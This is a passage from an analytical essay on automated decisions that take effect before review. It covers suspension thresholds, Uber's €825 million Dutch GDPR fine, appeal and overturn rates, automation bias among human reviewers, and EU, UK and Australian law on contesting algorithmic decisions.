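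### Irreversible harm, faster review and compensation

The 18% threshold is based only on the driver's lost earnings, but he may also miss a car payment and lose the car. If this happens to one wrongly suspended driver in five and costs €5,000, it adds €1,000 to the average harm. The effect of faster review depends on when the fraud causes harm.

| Situation | Harm of a wrongful suspension | Harm of leaving a fraudster active | Suspend at once if chance of error is below |
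|---|---|---|---|
| Review takes two weeks | €1,400 | €300 | 18% |
| One driver in five also loses his car | €2,400 | €300 | 11% |
| Review takes two days, fraud spread evenly | €200 | €43 | 18% |
| Review takes two days, fraud happens on the first night | €200 | €300 | 60% |

If both harms build up steadily, faster review reduces the harm from every mistake but does not change which choice is better. It also helps the driver keep his car, since two days without work are unlikely to make him miss a payment. If the fraud would happen on the first night, faster review greatly strengthens the case for immediate suspension, since the platform prevents the whole loss with little harm to innocent drivers.

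Some harms can't be sensibly valued in money. If an agency stops an older person's home care by mistake and she falls, restoring the care won't undo the fall. For such harms, the rule requires near certainty or an equally serious danger on the other side. German legislators have used irreversibility to limit what courts suspend in disputes over certain large infrastructure projects. When a court weighs the consequences of letting a project go ahead, it should normally suspend only the steps that threaten irreversible harm.

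Compensation moves a loss from one party to another but does not eliminate it. If the platform repaid a wrongly suspended driver €1,200 of his €1,400, he would be only €200 out of pocket, but the platform would bear the other €1,200. The threshold should therefore stay at 18%, which counts everyone's losses. Counting only the driver's loss would wrongly raise it to 300/500, or 60%. Compensation does give the platform a reason to avoid wrongful suspensions. A company that pays nothing for them but loses money to every fraudster will suspend too many people.

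Compensation also has to arrive in time. A refund after a year would not have saved the Eldridges' house, while an advance payment in the first month might have.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a euro the same weight for everyone. Losing a hundred euros harms a driver who is behind on his rent more than a company with a large reserve, so his loss should count for more than its amount. The formula also leaves out who benefits. If riders gain from quick suspensions and innocent drivers lose money because of them, a favourable total does not justify making those drivers bear the loss.

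An accusation can be harmful even if the accused person loses no money. A prompt refund would not have addressed the insult to the people Michigan falsely accused of fraud, or what employers might have thought of them.

The institution that wants to act immediately usually also estimates the chance of error. It has an incentive to guess low, and nobody else may have the data. HMRC's 2025 exercise shows how far a guess could be from the result. If the 59% of cases HMRC cleared or dropped were all mistakes, immediate suspension would pass the test only when paying an ineligible family during the enquiry is more than 1.4 times as harmful as stopping an eligible family's money. Since the payments are the same size, and HMRC could try to recover the wrong ones, that ratio seems very hard to defend.

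The formula also compares only two options and leaves out intermediate ones. For example, a platform could hold back the disputed fares and let the driver keep working, and an agency could deduct $20 a month instead of $150. Such measures often prevent most of the harm to one side with little harm to the other.

Legislators can also decide that people should not lose their livelihoods because of a program's decision alone, however low its error rate. Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) broadly does this.

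### Uber's automated deactivations

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the drivers objected, among other things, to losing access to their accounts through automated decisions. The Dutch data protection authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

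The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. When the software flagged possible fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. It also temporarily deactivated accounts with low ratings, and did so permanently if the ratings stayed low. The signs of fraud included taking detours that seemed designed to raise the fare and accepting trips with no apparent intention of completing them, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

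On 21 August 2026 the authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for making decisions with serious effects on drivers without any human involvement, and for not telling drivers enough about this. In a statement quoted by PPC Land, Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that drivers had lost their income "from one moment to the next" and that a person should have looked at the decisions first. The fine was the second largest under the GDPR and came to about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a legal maximum of 4%.

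Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026), it also said that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes its statement that the policies were "historic" and that drivers now get human review and can appeal. The Dutch authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* appeared on 8 October.

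The two sides disagree about whether a person reviewed the permanent deactivations, which Uber's records should settle. If Uber proves that someone did, part of the case against it would be much weaker. Uber cannot answer the rest of the case with its figure of 126 drivers, because that figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority has not published how many drivers were suspended for suspected fraud, or how many of them were innocent. It did not need to, because the GDPR's restriction applies to correct decisions too. The authority considers Uber's way of making decisions unlawful, but the case does not show how often the software was wrong.

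Uber's position during its appeal is also better than the drivers' was. A challenge does not normally suspend an official decision in the Netherlands, and the government commissioned de Vries and Winter to study whether it should suspend an administrative fine. But the Dutch statute that implements the GDPR already suspends data protection fines during a challenge, so Uber probably does not have to pay until its challenge is over, whereas the drivers lost their income immediately. Even if Uber had to pay now, a multinational company could borrow €825 million and get it back later far more easily than most drivers could go two weeks without earnings.

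The fine goes to the state, so it will not compensate the drivers either. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Stopping a fraud in progress

Uber should treat low ratings and safety complaints differently when deciding whether to suspend a driver. A low average rating is not a report of danger and is unlikely to become an emergency within a few days, so the company could warn the driver, let him respond and have somebody consider the case while he keeps working. A passenger's safety complaint could justify suspending him before the review.

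Suspected fraud can justify acting before review if waiting would let the person finish it. Banks do this when they block an unusual card payment and ask the customer to confirm it. A customer who made the payment loses a few minutes, while without the block a thief might have stolen the money by morning. A platform could also reasonably stop a hijacked account immediately if it is taking dozens of fake trips.

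A suspicious detour is a weaker case for suspending a driver before review, because that trip is already over. The platform could refund the passenger and hold back the disputed part of the fare. To justify taking away all the driver's work, it would need evidence that he was likely to do it again and that further detours would cost enough to warrant suspension.

Even in an emergency, the platform should block no more than it needs to, tell the driver why, and have someone examine the case within hours or a few days. If nobody examines it in time, the account should be reopened, so that the platform bears the burden of a slow review. An innocent driver should be paid his lost earnings without having to sue.

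EU law will require more than this in some respects. The Platform Work Directive, which has a deadline of 2 December 2026 for adoption into national law, requires a human to decide whether to suspend a worker's account, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*. Platforms must also answer a worker's request for review in writing, normally within two weeks. That is a long wait for a driver with no other income, and it would cost the driver in the invented example €1,400.

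## When the promised review is real

A suspended driver can reasonably wait two weeks for a review if somebody then has the power to reopen his account. "Comply now, be heard later" is an argument for patience only when the hearing takes place and can change the decision, and an appeal system can look complete on paper while falling well short of that.

### What a review needs

The claimant has to be able to reach the tribunal, which requires knowing there is something to challenge and having the time and money to challenge it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights told the British Parliament in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often don't know AI is affecting them, and that gaps in the law leave some of them without redress. Legislatures have also tried to keep people out of court with clauses that declare officials' decisions final. In 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada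 held unanimously that such clauses cannot prevent judges from reviewing whether a decision was lawful (Ignasiak, Theroux, Harding and colleagues, *Big Implications for Appeals from Administrative Tribunals*, 2026).

The review also has to come before the harm is done, and waiting times may be getting longer. In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) report record backlogs in British tribunals that hear appeals against officials, and ask whether AI is part of the explanation. In Australia, Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. A chatbot that helps the claimant write her appeal improves her access to the tribunal, but she may wait longer than five months if it helps everyone else too.

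The reviewer must be independent of the program as well as the agency. If a tribunal member checked the $3,000 by asking the agency to run its software again, she would get $3,000 again. She needs another way to work out the amount, such as from the payslips, and she needs to know which wage figure and rule the program used.

Finally, the reviewer needs the power to change the result. A tribunal that hears a full appeal can usually substitute its own figure. A court on judicial review normally asks only whether the decision was lawful, and may send the case back to an agency that still uses the same program. If the fault lies in the program's rule, someone must also be able to get the rule changed, or the claimant could win and then receive the same decision again.

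The European Union's system for disputes with online platforms meets some of these conditions much better than others. Under the Digital Services Act, a user can complain to the platform and then go to an outside dispute body. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there are eleven of these bodies, all currently free for users, and that the platform bears the costs whoever wins. Users therefore have good access to review, but the Act does not let these bodies impose a binding settlement, and they depend on the platforms for evidence.

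One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, asks the platform for the last piece of content it moderated on a suspended account. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* reports that the centre had more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts between April 2025 and March 2026. It received the material and decided on it in fewer than 150, so for most of these users the independent reviewer had nothing to review. Eder, Russo and colleagues also name platform participation and information-sharing as limits on the system in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

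Money can also affect the quality of a review. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fees, which lawmakers intended to reward quality, now reward quantity, and they call for an empirical study before the flaw becomes fatal. The concern is plausible because a body paid per case earns more by closing many cases than by examining a few closely.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

Some of the best figures on appeals come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people, and nearly all members need the insurer's approval before certain treatments. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures don't separate those from the rest. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests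 (7.7%) in full or in part.

Platforms in the EU handle far more cases. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms since the DSA began to apply, and that the platforms reversed about 50 million (30%) of them. Platforms reported about 3.8 billion decisions in six months of 2026 alone. Even if all the appeals had come in those six months, users would have contested only about 4% of the decisions.

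| Setting | Adverse decisions appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, fully or partly |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| EU platforms' internal complaints | Probably under 5% | 30% |

Success rates also differ greatly between insurers. In 2024, Kaiser reversed 51% of the refusals its members appealed, while Centene reversed 95.5%. Centene may have made worse initial decisions, or it may have given in more readily to anyone who appealed.

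The prospect of outside review may influence insurers' decisions. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers standard requests to the largest insurers in 2025, so its figures are not directly comparable with the table. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals, compared with 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two markets. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to look closely at a refusal when a member first appeals, which may help explain why they reverse more. The markets differ in other ways too, but if this explanation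 is right, independent review can help people whose cases never reach it.

### From the overturn rate to the error rate

Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed, but only 11.5% of refusals were appealed. Insurers therefore reversed 9.3% of all refusals, and nobody reviewed the 88.5% that were not appealed. Even if insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anything from 9.3%, if all the unappealed ones were right, to 97.8%, if all of them were wrong.

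The true share of wrong refusals within this range depends on how well people recognise a wrong refusal. Suppose patients with wrong refusals are *k* times as likely to appeal as patients with right ones. The odds that an appealed refusal is wrong are then *k* times the odds for all refusals. An appeal success rate of 80.7% means odds of about 4.2 to 1, so the odds for all refusals are about 4.2/*k* to 1.

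| Value of *k* | Share of all refusals that are wrong | Share of wrong refusals that appeals correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 12% |
| 10 | 29% | 31% |
| 40 | 9% | 98% |

Only the last column matters for provisional acceptance. The same published figures are consistent with appeals correcting nearly every mistake or missing almost nine in ten. Before telling claimants that its appeal system works, an agency would have to find out which is true by re-examining a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

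Even the lower limit of 9.3% depends on treating a reversed refusal as a mistake. KFF notes that some requests may have lacked a document, in which case the insurer could have been right to refuse based on the documents it had. The patient still waited for treatment that the insurer eventually agreed to cover.

### Reviewers who agree with the machine

The person who reviews an appeal may do little more than read the screen. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on a machine's cues instead of looking for information oneself. Researchers first identified it among cockpit crews, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023), and in public administration it matters most where an official works alongside a partly automated process.

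*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, an influential 2022 paper by the American technology policy scholar Ben Green, argues against relying on human oversight as a safeguard. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. In his view, the policies then make things worse by making faulty systems look respectable and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then show evidence that the planned oversight works. The paper helped prompt LOTI's *Humans in the Loop*, a research project on what council officers in London should do when they work with AI.

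Some later experiments support Green. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82% and 45%. All were trained specialists who could look directly at the evidence, which many benefits officers can't do.

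*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports less discouraging results from three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. They may defer too readily to both, so this does not show that they would catch an algorithm's mistakes, but it suggests that replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not remove the problem.

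In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused the child-maltreatment tool to show some wrong scores to the staff who screen calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the family, so a wrong score could look out of place.

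Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments, and their findings may reconcile these results. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. But where people were better than the system, the combination tended to do better than either alone. A reviewer will probably add little without information the program lacked, such as the claimant's payslips.

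### Helping reviewers disagree

The design of a reviewer's task can make disagreement with the system more likely. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people that compared ordinary AI recommendations and explanations with designs that forced people to think first, for instance by making them choose an answer before they saw the machine's. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it, and participants liked them least. An agency that chose its software by staff preference might therefore choose the version with which reviewers catch the fewest mistakes.

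In the claimant's case, a clerk would calculate the debt from her payslips and benefit record before seeing the $3,000 figure. This takes longer than clicking "confirm", but only contested cases need it.

An agency can also measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. If a reviewer changes 1% of the program's decisions, the program may be excellent, or the reviewer may be approving everything. Airports have the same problem with baggage screeners, who rarely see a real weapon, so some scanners insert fake images of weapons and record how many the screener finds. An agency could similarly add 50 files with known errors to its reviewers' queue. If they caught only four, it should stop telling people that a human checks their case.

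An institution that asks people to comply with a decision because it will be reviewed later breaks its promise if the review is a rubber stamp. Australian Public Law's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who thinks rubber-stamping can be a defensible way to get decent decisions at a tolerable cost. He may be right about routine first decisions, most of which nobody disputes, but his argument does not extend to a review that people were promised in return for complying.

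### What European and British law require

Article 22 of the GDPR, under which the Dutch authority fined Uber, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

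An institution cannot avoid Article 22 by employing someone to click "confirm". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, quotes guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities that require human involvement to be more than "a token review". The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The European Commission has tried to change that reading, but Rijo, writing in October 2026, still treats the original article as the law.

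The EU Court of Justice extended the article in its 7 December 2023 ruling on *SCHUFA*, a German credit agency. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank or other user "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have said that it only calculated a number, and the bank could have said that a person made the decision. The bank's employee would also have found it hard to review the decision meaningfully without knowing how the agency had arrived at the score.

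Britain has moved the other way. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have generally permitted significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use especially sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Article 22C gives the person affected the right to be told about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation, including on what counts as meaningful involvement.

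All four rights in Article 22C can come after the decision has taken effect. British law therefore relies more than EU law on people accepting automated decisions provisionally, and its fairness depends more on whether the human who intervenes can correct a wrong decision. An agency that answered the claimant's request by having a clerk read the program's output back to her would not have given her a review.

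Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems, which include many benefit systems, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The EU postponed this article, along with other rules, until 2 December 2027. The power to reverse an output is valuable, but awareness of a bias may not do much to cure it, and the Act does not require reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer.

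### The official who signs

The British safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If a program recommends a debt of $3,000 and an official considers the file and agrees, Article 22C gives the claimant no protection, even if the recommendation largely determined the outcome. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule of English law can fill part of this gap.

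The rule comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, and had little time to choose the next intake. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary concluded that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to abandon the plan. He lost in the House of Lords in 1976. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could select pupils adequately without them.

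Huq, writing in December 2026, argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation has the same duty, and that it covers the system as well as the facts of the case. The more he relies on the system, the more he needs to know about whether it is suitable and reliable. An official who let a model's fraud score settle the matter when nobody had asked how often it was wrong would be like the minister who never asked about the grammar schools.

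Courts enforce this duty lightly. They mostly let the authority decide what to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig doubts that this is sufficient for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information about a system's reliability can become so central that deciding without it is irrational.

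Huq's argument seems sound, though a clerk who signs 200 files a day cannot investigate a model. That responsibility belongs to the agency, which in practice would have to investigate the model before giving him the software. The duty to investigate would help less against an agency that made inquiries and ignored the answers. HMRC already knew that travel data could not establish residence by itself, and its trouble in 2025 came from failing to act on that knowledge.

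Sales, a judge, reaches a similar position. He suggests that public bodies might have to take reasonable steps to examine the risk of bias in any system they choose. Where the law gives an official discretion, he thinks using a program could be lawful if the official can show that his oversight was more than token, that he had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that he considered all the relevant data. It makes sense that the official should have to show this, since a claimant cannot find out how long someone looked at her file.

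### One case at a time

Suppose a coding fault produces 10,000 wrong bills, and the tribunal can hear 50 appeals a week. If everyone appealed, the hearings would take almost four years. If only 5% appealed, the tribunal would finish in ten weeks, but 9,500 wrong bills would remain. Appeals can't correct such a fault unless someone applies the first successful ruling to the other files.

An individual tribunal still has some leverage. Australia's federal tribunal has to reach the "correct or preferable" decision. *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (Australian Public Law, 2021) discusses Boughey's suggestion that a member who cannot understand an automated decision might be unable to conclude that it meets this standard. The agency would then have a reason to use software it can explain, because it could otherwise lose every contested case. The article also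 warns that departments might automate to avoid review if the courts could not review automated decisions, and it recommends amending the general review statutes to cover them.

Sales observes that English judicial review is built around individual justice and has no formal process for examining claims about the same algorithm together. He suggests that judges and litigants pick pilot cases or use group litigation. If there are signs of a systemic fault, he would shift to the authority the burden of explaining how the system works beyond the case at hand. He also wants authorities to disclose relevant facts before a claim begins, and judges to extend the usual three-month limit more readily, since outsiders may need longer to gather evidence about an opaque system.

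These proposals would help most with a fault in a fixed rule. In *A* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that judges should ask whether a policy can be operated lawfully, or whether they can see from the outset that it will produce unlawful results in a material and identifiable number of cases. It declined to let courts strike down a policy merely because it created an unacceptable risk of unfairness. A program that averages yearly income across fortnights could well fail the test, because anyone can say in advance which people it will treat wrongly. A statistical model that is wrong about 5% of people is harder to challenge this way if nobody knows which 5%.

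Sales accepts that courts are poorly equipped for statistical exercises. In earlier work, he suggested that they could refer suspected systemic faults to an expert commission on algorithms. That seems a better way to deal with the second kind of program than asking judges to estimate its error rate from the cases that happen to reach them.

If a court finds one automated decision unlawful, thousands like it may already have been made. Sales expects judges to look for orders that do justice between the parties but give the authority time to repair an expensive and generally effective system. The authority may need that time, but it should not keep collecting the disputed debts in the meantime. A court could suspend collection in the affected cases and let the rest of the program run.

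After the inquiry into Robodebt, Australia's Parliament gave the president of the new Administrative Review Tribunal the function of telling ministers, agencies and a revived Administrative Review Council about systemic problems in the tribunal's caseload, as the tribunal's *Identifying and Notifying Systemic Issues* explains. The council can hold inquiries. This arrangement would make it harder to treat a ruling like Carney's in 2017 as one person's good luck. But a minister who is told of a problem does not have to act. A stronger rule would require an agency that loses on a point affecting other people either to apply the ruling to all of them or to appeal within a fixed time.

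### A program as the first reviewer

If hearings take months, an agency might offer an automated review within minutes. American insurers already answer standard requests for approval in a median of about one day, which KFF thinks partly reflects their use of technology. But speed is not enough, since the insurers reversed 67% of appealed Medicare Advantage refusals in the same year.

A second program will miss the first one's mistakes when they come from data or rules that both programs use. Suppose that out of 100 wrong bills, 60 result from bad wage data and 40 from a faulty rule. Running the same program again finds none of them. A program with independently written rules that catches 80% of the rule errors, but uses the same data, finds 32. If it also collects payslips from each person and so catches 80% of the data errors, it finds 80. Most of the improvement comes from letting the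 person add evidence, so a form with only the question "Do you disagree?" would help little.

The law already limits automated reviews that go against the person. The DSA forbids platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. The French Constitutional Council ruled that an administrative appeal cannot be decided by an algorithm alone.

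Within these limits, an agency could let a program decide in a claimant's favour but not against her. The program could cancel a debt on its own when a payslip clearly contradicts the wage data, since the claimant would hardly object to losing a human hearing about money she no longer owes. The agency might occasionally be too generous, but it can check a sample of the cancellations. If the program did not find in her favour, her case would go straight to a person who had not seen its conclusion, and she would not need to file a new form or lose any of her time to appeal. The automated stage would shorten the queue for everyone who still needed a hearing. If the agency instead counted the program's refusal as the promised review, she would still have a debt figure that no person had looked at, as she did on 1 March.
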